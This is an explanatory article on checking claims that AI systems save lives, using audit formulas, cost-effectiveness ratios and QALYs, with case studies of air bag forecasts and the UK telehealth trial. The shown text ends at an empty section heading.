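# Checking claims that AI will save lives against cheaper alternatives

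## What a lives-saved claim says and how to check it

Companies, hospitals and governments often justify artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, on the roads and in disaster response by the number of deaths it would prevent. A *headline claim* is the number of lives that a system's promoters credit to it. They seldom show the calculation behind it. Epidemiologists and health economists have methods for making such calculations openly and for estimating what the same money would achieve elsewhere. These methods work for an AI system much as they do for a vaccine. An *audit* is a step-by-step check of a headline claim that produces a corrected number of *deaths averted* and a cost per death averted. Deaths averted are the deaths expected without the system minus the deaths with it over a stated period.

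Recent claims that AI saves lives concern driverless cars, disaster warnings and hospital alerts. In a New York Times essay published on 2 December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". He relied on data from the driverless-car company Waymo, whose cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads (CleanTechnica, 2025). Slotkin and 19 other clinicians made a similar case in an open letter in May 2026, citing a study by Waymo's own employees, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai that disaster deaths are "at least six times lower" where early-warning systems are comprehensive, and that AI can help to spread such systems (*Secretary-General: Early-warning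 systems are the most cost-effective protection against climate disaster*, 2026). Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reported the same month that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals introduced AI alerts.

Slotkin's figure is a crash rate, Guterres's compares countries, and the hospital figure compares patients at different times, so none of these is yet a number of deaths averted.

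### Compared with what, and for how many people

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Nobody can observe it, so it has to be estimated. Guterres's sixfold figure resembles one from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* reports that mortality is "nearly six times lower" in countries with more comprehensive warning systems than in countries with limited ones. But most countries with warning systems also have wider strategies for reducing disaster risk, and they may well have sturdier buildings. If a country with poor warnings acquired good ones and changed nothing else, its deaths might fall by much less than five-sixths.

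A *comparator* is the alternative that the audit compares the system with, such as current practice or a cheaper measure, and the choice can decide the result. The hospitals in the Rutgers study used the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score built into a widely sold records system that warns staff when a patient is getting worse. Edelson (2024) compared several deterioration scores on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the score ranks every patient who deteriorates above every patient who does not. The Epic index reached 0.808. The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, reached 0.831, and the best machine-learning model reached 0.895. A better ranking does not guarantee fewer deaths, but a hospital that already uses the non-AI score has less reason to expect a gain from the Epic index than a hospital with no score.

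*Uptake* is the share of the relevant people or events for which the system is in use and somebody acts on its output. Promoters tend to quote a larger number. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) say Google's river-flood forecasts reach more than two billion people in around 150 countries. That figure counts everyone for whom a forecast exists, whereas UNDRR considers a warning useful only if people receive it, understand it, trust it and act on it. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), an interviewer asked Slotkin what a small number of driverless cars could achieve. Slotkin gave an openly made-up example in which 30% adoption cuts deaths by 40%. The cut could exceed the share of cars replaced only if the new cars prevented crashes that other drivers cause or replaced the most dangerous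 driving first. Either is possible, but an audit would need evidence of it.

People also change their behaviour because a system exists, which economists call a *substitution effect*. Robotaxis may lead people to travel more, and health chatbots may replace visits to a doctor. In research that Gallup published in April 2026, 14% of recent US chatbot users reported that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a health professional in the previous 30 days, according to Medical Device Network. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary. We can't tell from the survey how many deaths, if any, resulted from skipping the others, but an audit has to allow for them.

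A claim may also rest on a *surrogate outcome*, a measure used in place of deaths, such as cancers detected or alerts raised. Researchers often have little choice, because deaths are rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, estimated that demonstrating a driverless car's reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. But converting a surrogate into lives saved requires a rate, such as deaths prevented per cancer detected, and some claims don't give one. NHS England (2026), writing about AI and robotic biopsy for lung cancer, expected its screening programme to diagnose up to 50,000 cancers by 2035, at least 23,000 of them at an earlier stage, "potentially saving thousands of lives". For "thousands" to mean even 2,000, about one in twelve of those earlier diagnoses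 would have to prevent a death, which may be true but needs to be shown. The 50,000 diagnoses also come from the screening programme as a whole, so the AI's contribution is only those that the programme would miss or delay without it.

In 2026, a British minister said that AI "is already saving lives". The evidence given in Newswav's *£20m artificial intelligence tech 'will speed up cancer diagnosis for millions'* was that a patient with a shadow on the lung might get an answer in four days instead of eight. The UK government's official announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, said more cautiously that the tools then entering research could "ultimately save lives" if successful.

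A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. Gomez Rossi, Rojas-Perilla and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support System*, modelled AI that helps dentists find decay on X-rays. In their main analysis, patients kept a tooth for an average of 62.4 years with AI and 60.9 without it. When the researchers assumed instead that dentists would treat whatever decay they found invasively, patients with AI lost their teeth sooner and paid more than patients without it, even though the AI found just as much decay as in the main analysis.

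### The audit formula

*Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* (Walker, Tam and Friberg, 2013) describes software that already applies this calculation in child health, estimating how many mothers and children a health programme would save. In the paper's example, 10,000 young children would die of diarrhoea without a new vaccine, the vaccine prevents half of these deaths among children who get it, and half the children get it. The vaccine therefore prevents 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500 deaths. *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, an evaluation of a phone service for mothers in India, explains that the tool also accounts for the share of deaths from each cause that a measure can affect.

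An AI system needs a longer chain than a vaccine, because it usually produces advice that someone must follow. Ueffing, Tugwell and colleagues (2009), in *Equity-oriented toolkit for health technology assessment and knowledge translation*, list five things that determine how well a treatment works in ordinary use: its efficacy, the accuracy of diagnosis, whether health workers comply, whether patients adhere, and coverage. With the same ideas in a form that suits AI, the audit formula is:

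Deaths averted = deaths expected without the system × share it could affect × share reached × share of outputs acted on × proportional fall in deaths when acted on − deaths caused by substitution effects and errors

Uptake is the product of two of these terms, the share reached and the share of outputs acted on.

The numbers in this example are invented. A country expects 10,000 deaths a year from some condition. A company's AI system cuts deaths by 20% when staff act on its advice, and the company announces that the system could save 2,000 lives a year. The auditor accepts the 20% and supplies the other figures needed to check the claim.

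| Step (invented numbers) | Multiply by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without the system | | 10,000 |
| Of a kind the system could affect | 50% | 5,000 |
| In places the system reaches | 40% | 2,000 |
| Where staff act on the output | 60% | 1,200 |
| Averted | 20% | 240 |

The corrected figure is 240, or 12% of the headline figure. None of the three shares is especially small, but multiplying them together produces a large reduction.

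If staff acted on 90% of outputs instead of 60%, the system would avert 360 deaths. Because the factors are multiplied, raising the effect from 20% to 30% would avert the same number, but training staff may well be easier than building a better model.

It is easy to get the shares wrong, because each has to be a share of the deaths on the line above it. Suppose the system reaches 40% of hospitals, but these are well-staffed city hospitals where only 20% of the relevant deaths occur. The right entry is 20%, and the answer is 120.

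The table also leaves the last term of the formula at zero. If 40 people die because they trust the system and skip care, or because staff follow bad advice, the system averts 200 deaths on balance.

### Average cost and extra cost

Suppose the system costs 24 million a year, in any currency, and averts 240 deaths, an average of 100,000 per death averted. A rival measure, perhaps more nurses at night, averts 160 deaths for 4 million, or 25,000 each. The country can choose only one of them.

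The AI system averts more deaths, so the average costs alone do not settle the matter. What the country needs is the *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* (ICER), the extra cost of one option over another divided by its extra health benefit:

ICER = (24 million − 4 million) ÷ (240 − 160) = 20 million ÷ 80 = 250,000 for each extra death averted

The average compares the AI system with doing nothing new, so it is the right figure if there is no alternative. The ICER compares the system with the rival. It is the right figure for someone who could avert the first 160 deaths for 4 million and is deciding whether to spend 20 million more to avert another 80. A promoter who quotes the average of 100,000 per death averted has calculated it correctly, but the last 80 deaths cost 250,000 each to avert.

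The ICER is also much more sensitive than the average to small corrections. Counting the 40 deaths from skipped care and bad advice raises the average from 100,000 to 120,000, which hardly seems enough to change a decision. But it also cuts the AI system's lead over the rival from 80 deaths prevented to 40, which doubles the ICER to 500,000.

If the country can have both measures, the calculation changes again. Walker and colleagues apply each further measure only to the deaths that remain after the one before, to avoid counting a life twice. The rival leaves 9,840 deaths. If the AI system averts the same 2.4% of these, it averts about 236, at a cost of roughly 102,000 each. The ICER of 250,000 therefore applies only if the country must choose between the two. The 102,000 figure depends on the two measures working independently. If night nurses mostly save patients the AI would have flagged,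 the AI will avert far fewer additional deaths.

All of this depends on *opportunity cost*, the benefit lost when money or staff time does not go to its best other use. If the country could spend the extra 20 million on something else that averts deaths at a cost of 25,000 each, it would avert 800 deaths instead of 80. This calculation assumes that such an option exists and could use the full 20 million at that cost per death averted, which has to be checked separately.

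### Lives, life-years and a payer's limit

Averting a death only postpones it, so it matters how long the person then lives. In Walker and colleagues' model, when more newborns survive, more children face the risks of the following years, so deaths at those ages rise even though the death rate stays the same. A study of adults that counts deaths only until patients leave hospital can similarly miss later deaths among those who were saved.

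Health economists therefore often count *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, such as two years in a state that people value at half of full health. Counting QALYs instead of deaths averted can reverse a ranking. In the invented example, suppose the AI system mainly helps very frail patients, who gain 3 QALYs each, while the rival mainly helps young adults, who gain 30 each. The AI system averts more deaths (240 against 160) but yields fewer QALYs (720 against 4,800). Economists call an option *dominated* when, like the AI system here, it costs more and yields less than its rival.

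Neither count is the correct one. Counting deaths treats every death averted as equal, whether the person gains a month or sixty years of life, while counting QALYs favours the young and, as critics have long objected, gives less weight to extending the lives of people with lasting illness or disability. But QALYs capture benefits that a count of deaths misses. AI that prevents blindness, for example, may be well worth having even if it averts no deaths.

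A payer decides by comparing the ICER with a *cost-effectiveness threshold*, the most it will spend for one additional QALY. If each death averted in the example brought 10 QALYs, whichever option averted it, the ICER of 250,000 per death would become 25,000 per QALY. A payer would then buy the AI system if its threshold were 30,000 and choose the rival if it were 20,000. Economists disagree about how high thresholds should be.

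Road and environmental agencies often use a different measure, the *value of a statistical life*. This is the total that people are willing to pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 50 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay 5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is 5 million. By that measure, an ICER of 250,000 per death prevented is very good value, even though the payer with a threshold of 20,000 per QALY rejected it. The value of a statistical life reflects what people would pay for their own safety, while the QALY threshold reflects what a limited health budget can afford. A promoter can therefore make a system look better by choosing the measure, and neither test shows that the system is the best use of the money.

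Gomez Rossi and colleagues applied these tools to real AI software. They modelled a lifetime of check-ups with and without AI, using studies in which the software was at least as accurate as an average doctor. For skin cancer in the United States, AI lowered the mean cost per person from $759 to $750, while QALYs stayed at 86.6. They assumed a fee of $8 per use, and above $16 AI became the worse choice. For diabetic eye disease in Brazil, AI raised the mean cost from about $533 to $559, while QALYs stayed at 8.42. Greater accuracy produced almost no health gain in either case. Their analysis left out opportunity costs, and including them could only have made the Brazilian result look worse.

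The study also shows how an ICER can mislead. The ratio was negative both for skin cancer, where AI saved money, and for eye disease, where it added cost. A negative ratio can mean an option is either cheaper and better or more expensive and worse. *Net benefit* avoids this ambiguity. It is the threshold times the change in QALYs, minus the change in cost, and an option with a positive net benefit is worth its price at that threshold. The researchers used it to estimate how likely each option was to be cost-effective for payers with different thresholds.

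### Where the numbers come from

Death registers can supply the first term of the formula, and installation records can supply the share reached. The effect on deaths is harder to measure. A randomised trial is the best source, because chance decides who gets the system and the other group shows what would have happened without it. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that counted deaths directly. Investigators assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a machine-learning warning system that analyses nurses' notes. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

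Trials also have weaknesses. The hospitals that volunteer for them tend to be keen, staff may carry new habits from one ward to the next, and many trials are too small or too short to count deaths. An auditor can also be too strict by multiplying a trial's result by the share of alerts that staff act on. Staff in a trial like this one already ignore some alerts, so the result reflects that loss, and multiplying by the share would count it twice.

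Without randomisation, researchers look for a comparison group that closely resembles the treated one. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which the software produced alerts for everyone but sent them to staff for only one of two groups. This design isolates the effect of sending the alerts, though the wards may have differed in other ways. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who are nearly as ill. The method provides little information about patients far from the threshold, and the study's main outcome was escalation of care, a surrogate. In a *staggered rollout*, sites start at different dates, and the sites still waiting serve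 as the comparison. The results are misleading if the best-prepared sites go first, or if something else changes during the rollout that affects early and late sites differently.

Before-and-after comparisons are the cheapest and the easiest to misread. If deaths have been falling by 5% a year for a decade and the trend continues, they will be almost 10% lower two years after a new system arrives, even if the system does nothing. Another problem is *regression to the mean*, which means that an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A hospital that averages 50 deaths a year from some cause might have 60 one year and buy an AI system in response. It can expect about 50 the next year even if the system has no effect, but the system will seem to have cut deaths by a sixth. Many years of earlier data help with both problems, and so does a comparison with similar hospitals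 that didn't buy a system.

In the Rutgers before-and-after comparison, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% drop in the odds of death. After adjusting for differences in patients' risk, the researchers put the drop at 18%. Rapid response teams, the specialists whom the alerts summon, attended these patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%. If the extra visits had caused the whole fall, every 100 of them would have had to prevent about 27 deaths, even on the adjusted figures, in a group where only 23 in 100 patients were dying to begin with. Extra visits alone are unlikely to account for that. Teams may also have arrived earlier, and the researchers credit a package that included staff training and greater awareness. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the programme. A hospital that bought the software without the rest of the package should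 expect a smaller benefit.

When no study covers the whole chain, a model has to combine evidence on its parts. Walker and colleagues' child-health model assumes that death rates and causes of death change only because coverage of health measures changes. The audit formula makes a similar assumption by starting from today's deaths. If roads or hospitals are getting safer anyway, a system that arrives in ten years will have fewer deaths left to avert. In tests, the child-health model's estimates nonetheless agreed closely with measured falls in deaths in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Mozambique. Its effect sizes draw on dozens of published reviews and studies. The effect size for an AI system often has to come from one or two studies, and should then be entered as a range.

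## Car air bags, forecast and measured

A front air bag is a cushion that inflates from the steering wheel or dashboard almost instantly in a head-on crash. Years before most cars had air bags, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) forecast how many lives they would save. It has since compared deaths in cars with and without them, so an auditor can check the main terms of the forecast against measurements.

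### The forecasts

William Coleman, transportation secretary under President Gerald Ford, estimated in the 1970s that air bags in every car "would probably save over twelve thousand lives annually". That was more than 40% of the roughly 27,000 front-seat deaths a year at the time. In 1977 NHTSA assumed that an air bag alone cut the risk of death by 40%, and an air bag with a lap belt by 66%. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a background paper written for Congress in 1982, gives these figures and puts more recent estimates at 6,000 to 9,000 lives. Drivers then wore seat belts 10 to 15% of the time, so for most people the air bag would have been the only protection. Nearly all the experience with air bags on the road came from about 10,000 large General Motors cars.

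NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) lowered the assumed effect of an air bag alone to between 20% and 40%. The agency expected air bags in every car to prevent 4,570 to 9,110 deaths a year if one in eight front-seat occupants also wore a lap and shoulder belt. Both ends of that range imply a baseline of about 24,000 deaths a year.

The same analysis also covered a cheaper alternative, state laws requiring people to wear the seat belts already in their cars. NHTSA expected such laws to prevent 5,920 to 7,510 deaths a year if 70% of people complied, and about half as many if 40% did. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required air bags or automatic belts, which wrap around occupants without their doing anything, in all new cars from the 1990 model year. But the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed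 belt laws first.

### Counting people who did not die

No record shows whose lives air bags saved, so researchers have to infer the effect from who died in the fatal crashes in NHTSA's database. *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane, 1996) estimates it in two ways.

The first relies on a rule that let carmakers install an air bag for the driver alone until 1993. In millions of cars, a front passenger would therefore go through the same crash as the driver without an air bag. Kahane compared driver and passenger deaths in these cars with deaths in slightly older cars of the same models.

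| Cars with both front seats occupied | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belts only | 2,516 | 2,715 | 0.927 |
| Belts and a driver air bag | 1,313 | 1,567 | 0.838 |

The ratio is 10% lower with the air bag. The second method compares frontal crashes with other crashes, because front air bags do little in side impacts and rollovers. In cars with belts only, 3,422 drivers died in frontal crashes and 1,841 in other crashes. With air bags the numbers were 1,691 and 1,121, which is 19% fewer frontal deaths than expected from the deaths in other crashes. Frontal crashes accounted for 65% of the deaths in cars with belts only, so the reduction across all crashes was 12%. Kahane left out models that gained anti-lock brakes in the same year as air bags, because those brakes were also shifting fatal crashes from frontal to other kinds.

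The average of the two results is 11%, with a margin of error from 7% to 15%. From this, NHTSA reasons that for every 89 drivers who die in cars with air bags, another 11 would have died without them. On this basis, Kahane estimated that driver and passenger air bags together saved 1,136 people from 1986 to 1995. *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 NHTSA review, gives a total of 27,022 by July 2008. NHTSA's current estimate is more than 50,000.

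These large totals accumulated over decades. Mercatus Center (1998) quotes an NHTSA total of 3,148 lives saved up to 1998, which leaves about 2,400 a year over the following decade. It also quotes a new NHTSA forecast of 3,200 a year once every light vehicle had two air bags. The new forecast is below the 1984 range, even though it includes the pickups and vans that the 1984 forecast left out.

### What a seat belt leaves for the air bag to do

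A lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%. Kahane estimated that an air bag cuts a belted driver's remaining risk by 9% and an unbelted driver's risk by 13%.

| | Deaths without air bag | Deaths with air bag | Deaths averted by air bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unbelted | 10,000 | 8,700 | 1,300 |
| All belted | 5,500 | 5,005 | 495 |

Most of the difference arises because the belt has already saved 4,500 of the people an air bag might have saved. The two percentages are uncertain, partly because survivors sometimes lie to the police about whether they wore a belt. But even if the air bag cut risk by 11% in both groups, it would prevent 1,100 deaths among the unbelted and only 605 among the belted.

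In 1983, 14% of drivers wore seat belts. At that rate, air bags would avert about 1,190 of the 10,000 deaths. At the 2009 rate of 84%, they would avert about 620. The early counts are consistent with this. NHTSA credited air bags with saving 3,148 people by 1998, and 72% of them were unbelted, although Kahane reports that two-thirds of drivers were already wearing belts by 1993.

### Filling the fleet

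Regulators first proposed an air bag rule in 1969, to take effect in 1972. Lawsuits, changes of administration and opposition from carmakers delayed it, and General Motors stopped offering air bags after 1976. A 1984 rule took effect in stages, but carmakers could satisfy it with automatic seat belts instead. Buyers preferred air bags, and over 95% of 1995 model cars had one for the driver. Congress made air bags compulsory for the driver and front passenger in cars built after September 1997 and light trucks built after September 1998.

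Uptake on the road lagged far behind uptake in showrooms, because most people were still driving older cars. If new vehicles replace one-fifteenth of the fleet each year, only a third of vehicles have a new device five years after it becomes standard. NHTSA estimated that 82% of vehicles on the road had a driver air bag in 2009, and expected 92% by 2020. (Automated vehicles would spread just as slowly if people bought them only to replace old cars.)

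The 1984 figures were annual totals for a fully equipped fleet. Even the lower 1998 forecast of 3,200 lives saved a year comes to 32,000 over ten years, while Kahane counted 1,136 in the first ten. The type of car also affected the result. The earliest air bags were mostly in luxury cars, but in 1989 and 1990 carmakers concentrated on sporty models with many young drivers, where an air bag probably averted more deaths than in an average car.

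### Deaths caused by air bags

Early air bags inflated with enough force to kill people who were too close. The victims included infants in rear-facing seats, unbelted children thrown forward by hard braking, and short drivers, mostly women, who sat near the wheel. According to NHTSA's regulatory notice *49 CFR Part 571*, air bags had saved about 1,500 drivers and killed 19 by November 1996, or one death for every 79 drivers saved. On the passenger side, they had saved about 164 people and killed at least 33, including 32 children, or one death for every five people saved.

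The 1982 background paper considered the danger to children and concluded that the evidence showed no significant problem. But that evidence came from a trial fleet of about 10,000 cars. By late 1996, air bags had inflated more than 800,000 times and killed at least 52 people. That is roughly one death per 15,000 inflations, a risk that a trial of that size was unlikely to reveal.

From 1997, NHTSA let carmakers use a different crash test, which allowed them to install less forceful air bags. From the 2003 model year, carmakers began to introduce designs that can adjust to the occupant or stay folded when a child is in the seat. Parents changed their habits too. In 1996, 78% of parents thought a child of eight or under could safely ride in front of an air bag, and by 2002, 18% did. NHTSA confirmed one death from an air bag in 2008, in a car with an older design.

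NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to air bags inflating in minor or moderate crashes, about 1% of the number of lives air bags saved. Kahane's 11% already counts drivers killed by air bags among the driver deaths, so an auditor shouldn't subtract them again. His estimate for passengers leaves out children under 13, so an auditor has to subtract their deaths separately. The children's deaths would also weigh more heavily in a count of QALYs.

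### Cost, and the cheaper rival

NHTSA expected two front air bags to cost $364 over a car's lifetime, including extra fuel. Assuming sales of about ten million cars a year, the total would be $3.64 billion a year. Dividing that by the 1984 forecast gives $400,000 to $800,000 per death averted.

Belt laws needed no new equipment, and they would have matched even the lower of those figures if enforcement and inconvenience had cost less than about $2.4 billion a year. Inconvenience belongs in that total because many drivers left their belts off, judging the protection not worth the time and bother, according to research cited in *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024). Belt use still tripled between 1984 and 1987 as states passed laws, and 49 states eventually had one. Kahane thinks the air bag rule itself "broke the logjam" on these laws. If so, some of the lives that belts saved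 should be credited to the rule, though not to the air bags.

A country can have both belt laws and air bags, so it is more useful to ask what air bags add once people have belts. In a 1997 study in the medical journal JAMA, John Graham and colleagues at Harvard modelled ten million new vehicles over 20 years with belts alone, with a driver air bag added, and with both driver and passenger air bags added, as MUSC's *Passenger air bags can kill children* describes. A driver air bag cost about $24,000 per QALY gained, and adding a passenger air bag cost about $61,000 per QALY. A payer willing to spend up to $50,000 per QALY would buy the driver air bag but not the passenger one. The passenger air bag does worse largely because the seat is often empty. Only 4,896 of the 27,022 people in NHTSA's 2008 count were passengers.

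### Do drivers with air bags take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drive less carefully, so safety rules had moved deaths from car occupants to pedestrians without reducing the total. In the audit formula, this would be a substitution effect.

Kahane's methods can't test this. Suppose 100 drivers and 108 passengers die in cars without air bags. Driver air bags then cut drivers' risk of dying in a crash by 10%, but drivers speed up and the number of deadly crashes rises by 10%. The deaths become 99 drivers and 119 passengers. The ratio of driver to passenger deaths has fallen by 10%, so the air bag would appear to work under Kahane's first method, although more people are dying. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, make this objection to all research that looks only at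 crashes. In a 2006 study with Fred Mannering, the same two economists found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit of air bags.

There is also evidence against Peltzman. The 1982 background paper says critics had challenged both his data and his theory. It also reports that Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts had almost the same rate of accident claims as Rabbits without them, which is hard to explain if better protection makes people reckless. Maheshri and colleagues found that driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking cut fatal accidents by nearly two-thirds, even counting any change in how people drove. That result does not apply directly to air bags, because they only reduce injuries in a crash, while driver-assistance systems prevent crashes.

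Deadly crashes would have to become about 12% more common to cancel an 11% cut in drivers' risk. That seems a large effect for a device that most drivers never see working, but the 2006 result is a reason to treat NHTSA's totals as an upper estimate, because they equal deaths averted only if air bags did not change how people drive.

### What the 1984 forecast got right and wrong

Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, compared NHTSA's 1984 assumptions about air bags with data from 1997. They found that NHTSA had overestimated the effect of air bags and how many people would die or be injured without them, and had underestimated belt use. Air bags were less cost-effective than the 1984 figures implied, though Thompson and colleagues still considered them a reasonable investment.

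The next table shows the effect of two of these errors. It starts from the same 24,000 deaths, uses 84% as the later rate of belt use, and assumes that belted and unbelted people have equally dangerous crashes.

| Assumptions | Deaths averted by air bags each year |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's in 1984 | 4,570–9,110 |
| NHTSA's, but with 84% belt use | about 1,900–2,700 |
| NHTSA's, but with the measured effects of 13% and 9% | about 3,000 |
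| Both changes | about 1,600 |

Accounting for belt use alone cuts the forecast by more than half. With both changes, the cost per death averted rises from $400,000–$800,000 to about $2.3 million. The table's figure of 1,600 deaths averted a year is lower than the 2,400 a year that NHTSA counted between 1998 and 2008, but that count includes light trucks, and fewer people wore belts for most of that decade. People in serious crashes are also less likely than other drivers to have been wearing a belt.

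NHTSA overestimated how much air bags would help unbelted people. It expected an air bag to cut their risk of death by at least 20%, but the measured figure was 13%. Its forecast for belted people was almost exactly right. Its 1984 estimates imply that adding an air bag to a lap and shoulder belt would cut the remaining risk by 8 to 10%, and Kahane measured 9%. NHTSA also correctly expected belts to cut the risk by 40 to 50%. On the table's assumptions, the rise in belt use prevents about 8,000 deaths a year, more than the middle of NHTSA's forecast for air bags.

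## Remote monitoring and electronic records in health care

In December 2011 the British government announced that monitoring chronically ill patients at home had cut deaths by 45% in a large randomised trial, the Whole System Demonstrator, and that it would extend the technology to three million people. Less than two years later, fewer than 2,400 patients in the areas leading the expansion were using it. The government had far better evidence from the trial than NHTSA had for its air bag forecasts, but an audit still shows the headline claim to be much weaker than it first appears.

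### How the trial worked

The trial tested *telehealth*, equipment that patients use to take measurements at home and send them to health workers. It ran in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham and was open to adults with diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. Depending on their illness, patients received a glucose meter, weighing scales or a device that measures oxygen in the blood. They took readings up to five days a week and answered questions about their symptoms. Nurses at a monitoring centre watched the results and followed protocols when a reading looked worrying.

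Local staff thought patients and doctors would not accept randomising individual patients, so the researchers randomised whole general practices, a design called a *cluster-randomised trial*. Patients at some practices got telehealth, while patients at the others got usual care and were offered telehealth a year later. The trial included 3,230 people from 179 practices (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012, *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality*).

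### The announcement

The Department of Health's *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011) listed the results as percentages: falls of 20% in emergency admissions, 14% in planned admissions and 8% in hospital costs, and, as the more striking result, a 45% fall in deaths. The journal paper behind these figures did not appear until June 2012, and Goodwin (2012), in *Jumping the gun in the telehealth steeplechase?*, called the early release controversial. Prime Minister David Cameron said, "We've trialled it, it's been a huge success," according to The Independent's *Cameron plans early access to new drugs for patients*.

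The government's campaign, Three Million Lives, also covered *telecare*, meaning alarms and sensors that help frail people live at home. The department was still waiting for the final results of its telecare trial, which *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* later reported. Within a year, 46.8% of people with telecare went into hospital, compared with 49.2% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

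Ministers never converted the 45% into a number of lives. In the trial, 8.3% of patients with usual care died within 12 months, compared with 4.6% of those with telehealth, a difference of 37 deaths per 1,000 patients. If telehealth benefited three million people as much, it would avert 111,000 deaths a year. England had about 450,000 deaths a year at the time, so home monitoring would have had to prevent about a quarter of them.

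### The published results

| Over 12 months | Telehealth | Usual care | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 4.6% | 8.3% | Odds ratio 0.54 (0.39–0.75) |
| Admitted to hospital at least once | 42.9% | 48.2% | Odds ratio 0.82 (0.70–0.97) |
| Emergency admissions per person | 0.54 | 0.68 | Rate ratio 0.81 (0.65–1.00) |

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio for deaths is far from 1, and chance alone is a poor explanation for it. The hospital results are weaker. The confidence interval for emergency admissions just reaches 1, and Steventon and colleagues found no clear difference in planned admissions or hospital costs, although the department had announced falls in both. Hospital care cost £188 less per patient with telehealth, before counting the cost of telehealth.

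### Why researchers doubted the fall in deaths

Part of the apparent benefit came from a rise in emergency admissions among control patients at the start of the trial. They averaged 0.13 admissions each in the three months before the trial and 0.18 in its first three months, with no similar jump among telehealth patients. Without those first three months, the difference in the share of patients admitted to hospital would not have been statistically significant. Some control patients may have become anxious on learning that they would have to wait a year for telehealth. Recruiting staff may also have noticed untreated problems during their visits and sent control patients to hospital, while leaving similar problems in the telehealth group to the monitoring nurses.

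Recruitment is a bigger worry for the result on deaths. Randomising practices makes the practices comparable, but staff recruited patients individually and often knew which group a practice was in. A recruiter might have passed over very ill people who would struggle with the equipment. Telehealth practices typically supplied 8.5 patients each and control practices 12. The researchers wrote to 15,171 people and only about a fifth joined, so the patients in the two groups could have differed considerably.

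The recorded differences between the groups were small, though several favoured telehealth. Control patients were on average 1.2 years older, and their hospital care had cost more in the 90 days before the trial (£506 against £427). Death rates in later life roughly double with every eight years of age, so the age gap would explain about 11% more deaths among controls, but they had 80% more. The result also held after adjustment for a score that predicts emergency admissions from 72 items in patients' records. If recruitment produced the effect, it did so through differences in health that were not in the records.

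Steventon, Grieve and Bardsley (2015), in *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, looked for such differences by matching trial patients to the most similar people outside the trial, based on 65 characteristics. They drew the matches from 88,830 people in the same areas who had one of the three illnesses.

| Patients in the matched comparison | Deaths in the trial group | Deaths among matched outsiders | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
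|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care (1,293) | 74 (5.7%) | 37 (2.9%) | 2.17 (1.16–4.08) |
| Telehealth (1,229) | 34 (2.8%) | 26 (2.1%) | 1.50 (0.57–3.94) |

The first row compares two groups that both received usual care, so their death rates should be about the same, but twice as many people died in the trial's control group as in the other group. The second row shows no sign that telehealth saved lives, though its interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

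One possible explanation is that the trial attracted people who were sicker than their records suggested, so both groups started at high risk and telehealth brought its group's death rate back to nearly normal. Another is that the sicker people ended up mainly in the control group, in which case telehealth need not have prevented any deaths. The researchers found it hard to see how taking part in a trial could make usual care so much deadlier. They thought it more likely that the records were missing something about how ill people were, which is consistent with both explanations.

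Other evidence makes the second reading more likely, at least in part. Reviews of earlier trials suggested that telemonitoring probably reduces deaths from heart failure, but tended to find no effect on deaths in diabetes or COPD. The Demonstrator's effect across all three illnesses was larger than the reviews found for heart failure alone. Some reduction in deaths is plausible, but 45% is probably too high.

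### How fewer deaths can still be poor value

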